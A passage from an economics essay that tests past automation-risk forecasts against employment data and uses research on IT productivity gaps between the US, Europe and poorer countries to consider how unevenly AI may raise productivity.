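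Employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher risk scores. Georgieff and Milanez divided 38 occupation groups into a riskier and a safer half. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half and 18% in the safer half, with each group given the same weight regardless of size. The time workers had spent with their current employer also fell more in riskier occupations, by about one month over the seven years for each extra 10 percentage points of risk, after allowing for age.

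The OECD concluded that its scores had predicted employment growth by occupation well, but dividing the occupations into halves hides some large misses. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with half of their jobs above the cut-off, yet their employment grew faster than that of any other group except information technology professionals. Employment fell most, by 13.5%, among "other clerical support workers", who ranked only 15th for risk.

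The scores may also have succeeded partly because they track workers' education. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of the highly educated. A forecast that graduate occupations would grow faster might have done nearly as well, but the OECD brief does not compare the two.

The forecasts did worse for national totals. Countries with a higher average risk of automation in 2012 did not have slower employment growth afterwards, even after Georgieff and Milanez allowed for differences in wealth, taxes, regulation and labour institutions. On its web page for the brief, the OECD goes further and says employment grew faster in those countries. One possible explanation is that automation raised productivity, which lowered prices and increased demand. Productivity did grow faster in the higher-risk countries, but several of them,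 including Slovakia, Poland and Lithuania, were poorer economies that might have been catching up anyway.

This record can't show whether Frey and Osborne's 47% was too high. Their claim concerned what machines could do, and a country can automate many jobs while creating more elsewhere. The OECD test also doesn't use their scores. But employment growth is evidence against the popular reading of such figures as losses to expect soon. By 2016, estimates of what was technically possible were often presented as warnings with a time frame. IBTimes UK, for example, reported that more than half of people in the five South-East Asian countries "could lose their jobs to automation in the next 20 years".

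### South-East Asia ten years later

The OECD test included no low-income or lower-middle-income countries, so it is weak evidence about the figures for India, Ethiopia or Vietnam. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) provides some more recent evidence for Southeast Asia. If the five countries had been losing the 137 million jobs evenly over 20 years, almost 70 million would have gone by 2026, more than a quarter of all their jobs. The ILO found no widespread disruption. Employment was still growing in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, though in some of them it grew more slowly for young workers than for older ones.

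This is only an indirect check on the 2016 forecast, because the ILO grouped occupations by their exposure to generative AI instead of by the older scores. The 2016 study put 88% of Cambodian garment workers at high risk, but the ILO's grouping doesn't show whether garment work has grown more slowly than other work.

The two ILO studies also rank the countries quite differently.

| | High risk of automation (2016 study) | Exposed to generative AI (2026 study) |
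|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 70% | 20.8% |
| Cambodia | 57% | about 21% |
| Indonesia | 56% | 21.7% |
| Philippines | 49% | 28.1% |
| Thailand | 44% | 20.6% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Four of the countries are almost level in the second column, so their order there means little. But the Philippines, which has a large outsourcing industry, clearly moves from near the bottom in the first column to the top in the second.

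### A ranking for a different technology

Frey and Osborne expected automation to come in two waves. The first would cover jobs in transport, office support and factory production. The second would follow a slowdown and begin once machines became capable of creative and social work, which the pair thought unlikely within a decade or two. They therefore rated most jobs in management, finance, education, the arts, engineering and science as low risk.

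Generative AI has not followed that order. Both the old and the new scores are high for office support, but the Felten scores are also high for financial managers, for example. Frey and Osborne's probabilities fall as pay rises, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that scores on the newer measures tend to be higher for high-wage jobs.

The order of countries has also reversed. The older scores put Romania above Sweden and Ethiopia above the OECD average, while the newer ones rank rich countries highest. The World Bank's headline figure for poorer countries fell from two-thirds of jobs in 2016 to 4.5% in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only generative AI and only the jobs most open to automation, so the drop doesn't mean the risk has fallen.

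A ranking of occupations can thus remain useful for several years across similar countries, but it can fail when the technology changes. Today's AI scores might fail, for example, if robots became good at manual work. Exporting the scores produces national totals, which most of the headlines reported, but these totals have a weaker record. They did not predict employment growth even while the ranking of occupations remained useful.

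Employment growth is also a harder test for AI exposure scores than it was for the older scores. Between 2012 and 2019, the riskier occupations mostly employed people with less education, so any long-term shift towards graduate work would have made those scores look more accurate. Many of the occupations most exposed to generative AI employ graduates, so the same shift would now make the scores look less accurate. If such an occupation would have grown by 18% over seven years without AI, and AI reduced that growth by 10 percentage points, it would still grow by 8%, faster than the riskier half of occupations did before 2019. AI could therefore have a substantial effect on jobs even where exposed occupations continue to grow, as in South-East Asia.

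## How computers raised productivity in some economies and not others

The forecasts of 2013 to 2016 were about what machines might one day do, but economists have measured how much computers added to output in several countries. This makes information technology (IT) a more direct precedent for productivity estimates. American productivity growth sped up after 1995 while European growth slowed, although firms in both places could buy much the same computers at similar prices. An economist who measured the American gain in 2000 and applied it to Europe would have overestimated European productivity growth.

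### A gap within the same industries

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *Americans Do IT Better*, cite these yearly growth rates for output per hour worked:

| | 1980–1995 | 1995–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Europe | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The United States gained about 9% on Europe in productivity between 1995 and 2006. If the earlier rates had continued, Europe would have gained about 11% on the United States. The gap has lasted. *Understanding the EU US Gap* (2025), a review from the Swedish employers' association Industriarbetsgivarna, reports that researchers share the view that EU productivity has fallen behind over three decades.

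van Ark, O'Mahoney and Timmer (2008), in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, blame the slower emergence of a knowledge economy in Europe, including lower investment in IT. European makers of computers and semiconductors did about as well as American ones. The difference arose mainly in industries that use computers heavily, such as wholesale and retail trade, finance and business services. Some of the American gains in finance may have been illusory, as the 2008 crisis suggested, so Bloom and colleagues leave that industry out.

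Europe has shops and wholesalers too, but its shops and American shops gained different amounts from their computers. Adjusting the American estimate for Europe's mix of industries would therefore have corrected little of the error. The OECD's model for the G7 assumes the same gain per task in every country, so it cannot account for this kind of difference.

### American owners in Britain

The cause could lie in the country or in its firms. At home, American firms had tougher competition, lighter regulation, a larger market and more graduates to hire. They may also have been run differently. Comparing the United States with Europe can't separate these explanations, because most American firms operate in America.

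Bloom and colleagues therefore studied American-owned establishments in Britain to test whether the advantage came from being in America or from how American firms operate. An American-owned wholesaler in Leeds and a German-owned one nearby both dealt with British customers, wages and laws. The American-owned one should have gained more from its computers only if the advantage came from how it operated.

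The data cover more than 11,000 British establishments between 1995 and 2003. American companies owned about 8% of them and other foreign multinationals 31%. The team estimated how each establishment's output per worker changed as its stock of IT equipment grew, controlling for its other inputs and industry trends. In industries that use IT heavily, 10% more IT was associated with about 0.5% more output per worker under American owners but only 0.1% under British or other foreign owners. In other industries, ownership made no detectable difference.

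American owners had no such advantage with materials or other equipment. That counts against several other explanations. For example, if multinationals had been shifting profits to Britain on paper, all their inputs should have looked more productive.

American companies might still have bought the British businesses that were already best at using computers. To check, Bloom and colleagues looked at establishments that changed hands. Before the takeovers, those that American firms would buy gained no more from IT than those that went to other buyers. Afterwards they gained more, but only from the second year, which suggests that the new owners needed time to reorganise the work. This test is weaker than the main result because it has only 261 pre-takeover observations, and the change after an American takeover is significant only at the 10% level.

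To find out what the owners did differently, the team studied 720 firms in seven European countries. Interviewers asked managers open questions about hiring, promotion, pay and how they dealt with poor performers, then scored the answers without telling the managers. American-owned firms scored higher, mostly because they promoted and rewarded strong performers more readily and removed weak ones sooner. Firms with high scores gained more from computers, whether or not they were American-owned. Once the analysis included these scores, the estimated American advantage with computers fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Other management practices, such as setting targets or monitoring production, had no significant effect on the gain from computers.

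### How much of the gap this explains

Bloom and colleagues estimate that better use of IT explains about half of the difference in growth between the United States and Europe. For each 1% increase in IT, American-owned establishments in IT-heavy industries gained an extra 0.037% in output per worker. The stock of IT was growing by about 22% a year on both sides of the Atlantic, and these industries employed about half of all workers. If all American firms had the same advantage, it would have added

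**0.5 × 22% × 0.037 ≈ 0.4 percentage points a year**

to American growth, against a total gap of at least 0.8 points. The margin of error on the 0.037 is wide, however. It allows for anything from 0.1 to 0.7 points a year, or from about an eighth of the gap to almost nine-tenths. The calculation also assumes that a typical firm in Ohio is as good with computers as a multinational's British branch, which may be generous.

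All the establishments in the British study were in Britain, so it can't measure what they would have gained elsewhere or rule out an effect of the country. Countries also shape how their firms are run. Bloom and colleagues link American management practices to strong competition, a large supply of graduates and flexible labour law. Across countries, their management scores correlate at 0.71 with a World Bank index of how easily employers can hire and dismiss staff. But Germany's management score is second only to that of the United States despite strict labour law, and American-owned firms in Europe score well under European rules.

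### Italy and its neighbours

Italy's labour productivity stopped growing in the mid-1990s, just as American growth took off. *Diagnosing the Italian Disease* (Zingales, 2015), an early version of research with Bruno Pellegrino, links the slowdown to a failure to take full advantage of computers. The abstract attributes this failure largely to how Italian firms choose and promote managers, with family ties and connections often counting for more than merit. Promotion on merit is also among the practices associated with larger gains from IT in Bloom and colleagues' survey, which ranked Italy ninth and Portugal tenth of 12 countries for managing people.

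Zingales found no evidence that the euro or protective labour law caused the slowdown, but did find support for the explanation that Italy's many small firms could not cope with Chinese competition. This is hard to separate from the explanation based on promotion, because small family businesses are also the firms most likely to promote relatives. If small size is the problem, Italian firms with hundreds of employees should gain as much from AI as German ones, but if promotion is the problem, many of the large firms will gain less too.

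*The IT revolution and Southern Europe's two lost decades* (Schivardi and Schmitz, 2020) estimates how much of southern Europe's lost productivity growth weak management could explain. Its model, calibrated with firm-level data, accounts for 35% of the growth that Italy lost relative to Germany between 1995 and 2008, 47% for Spain and 81% for Portugal. Poor management limits what a firm gains from IT, and IT makes good management more valuable, so poorly managed firms are at a greater disadvantage than before. Computers also raised wages in other countries, which drew skilled workers away from southern Europe.

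In the model, only policies that improve management narrow the gap, while subsidies for IT or education do not. Government spending on AI subscriptions might be similarly ineffective. But management accounts for only 35% of the shortfall in Italy, the country most often used to illustrate this explanation.

### Earlier arrival, wider gaps in use

The evidence above covers only computers and fairly rich economies. Comin and Mestieri (*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, 2017) studied 25 major technologies from the past two centuries, including steamships, telephones and personal computers, in 139 countries. They plotted the use of each technology relative to a country's GDP over time. The curves had much the same shape in every country, but some started later and some stayed lower.

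From these curves they estimated two quantities:

- The adoption lag is the time between the invention of a technology and its arrival in a country. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right. The average lag was 42 years.
- The intensity of use describes how high the curve is once the lag no longer matters, after allowing for income and general productivity. Averaged over all the technologies, intensity outside the West was 47% of the Western level. (Comin and Mestieri count Japan as Western.)

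The 47% compares a parameter of the model. A 1% change in that parameter changes the use of a technology by several per cent, so the figure does not mean that other countries had 47% as many telephones.

Over the two centuries, adoption lags shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones, as Frey and colleagues' steamship and computer examples show, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Incomes in Western countries were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the nineteenth-century divergence to lags and the twentieth-century divergence to intensity. Together, lags and intensity account for 75% of the growth in the income gap. In 2016, Frey and colleagues quoted a figure of 82% for intensity alone, presumably from an earlier version of the research.

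The study does not explain why intensity diverged. The parameter captures everything that limits the use of one technology in one country, from missing roads for lorries to industries that lobby against a competitor. Poor management could be one cause, but the method can't separate it from the others.

### Is AI following the same pattern?

AI has arrived far faster than any of those 25 technologies, since in most countries anyone with an internet connection can use a new model soon after its release. Countries still differ greatly in how much they use AI. It is too early to tell whether these gaps come from late adoption, in which case they will close, or from differences in how intensively countries use AI, in which case they may persist.

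A simplified version of Comin and Mestieri's model shows why. Under settings they consider a reasonable approximation, the number of machines in use grows roughly in proportion to the years since the technology arrived. The table compares two invented countries with a leader.

| Years since the leader started | Country that starts two years late | Country that starts on time but always uses half as much |
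|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% of the leader's use | 50% |
| 10 | 80% | 50% |
| 20 | 90% | 50% |

ChatGPT appeared four years ago, which is when the two countries look identical.

Real data from Italy show the same ambiguity. Bick and colleagues found that 26% of Italian workers used AI in early 2026, the same share as in America in late 2024. The American share had since risen to 43%. The gap could be a delay of about 15 months, or a lasting difference in which Italians use AI at 60% of the American rate. If it is a delay, Italy should reach 43% around the middle of 2027. If it is a lasting difference and American use rises to 60%, Italian use will reach only 36%.

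In poorer countries, the spread of AI looks more like the older pattern of early arrival and limited use. Firms there have caught up with American firms in using AI at all, but less so in complex applications. Internet users in rich countries use ChatGPT at 36 times the rate of those in poor countries. This gap could be mostly a delay that closes over the following few years, because users in rich countries presumably passed the low-income rate of 0.7% within months of the release. But Comin and Mestieri's record of earlier technologies gives little reason to expect the gap to close, since gaps in use widened even as technologies arrived faster.

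### What is different about AI

Firms had to buy computers before they could benefit from them, and American firms had more IT per hour worked than European ones throughout the period. Basic use of AI needs only a phone or computer, which the worker often already has. This should shorten delays, but less so for larger projects that connect AI to a firm's records, and small firms in particular fall behind on those.

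Falling prices can widen the productivity gap between countries, so they are a limited reason for optimism about AI. Computers were also becoming much cheaper after 1995, when the gap between the United States and Europe opened. If some firms get more from each extra unit of a technology, lower prices increase their lead because every firm buys more of it. In the calculation above, if the stock of IT had grown by 44% a year instead of 22%, the American advantage would have been 0.8 percentage points a year instead of 0.4. Low prices help most where cost keeps people from using AI at all, as it may for a shopkeeper in Malawi but probably doesn't for a manufacturer near Milan.

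The best argument that AI will break the pattern is that it can do some of the reorganising itself. An AI agent can convert old records, connect programs and write instructions for staff, work that once required consultants or an unusually capable manager. If it does so well, badly run firms might gain more than they did from computers. But in the closest test so far, the Kenyan trial, an AI adviser helped owners whose businesses were already doing well and set back the rest. That trial used a 2023 model that could only give advice, however, and today's agents can carry out much of the work.

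Managing people will be harder to hand over to software. Software can recommend the best candidate for a job, but it can't make the owner of a family firm choose that person over a relative. In the Danish survey of chatbot users, use was far higher where employers encouraged it and provided tools and training, which suggests that management decisions still matter. Management may also explain part of the American lead over Europe in AI use at work, since differences in workers, industries and workplace size account for only a little over half of it.

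In 2012, Bloom and colleagues suggested that American firms might pull ahead again in another wave of rapid technological change, because their way of managing people would help them use the new technology. They expected American-owned firms in Asia to have the same advantage. If this proves true of AI, a country's gain will depend partly on who owns its firms, and two countries with the same industries and labour law could get quite different results from the same software.
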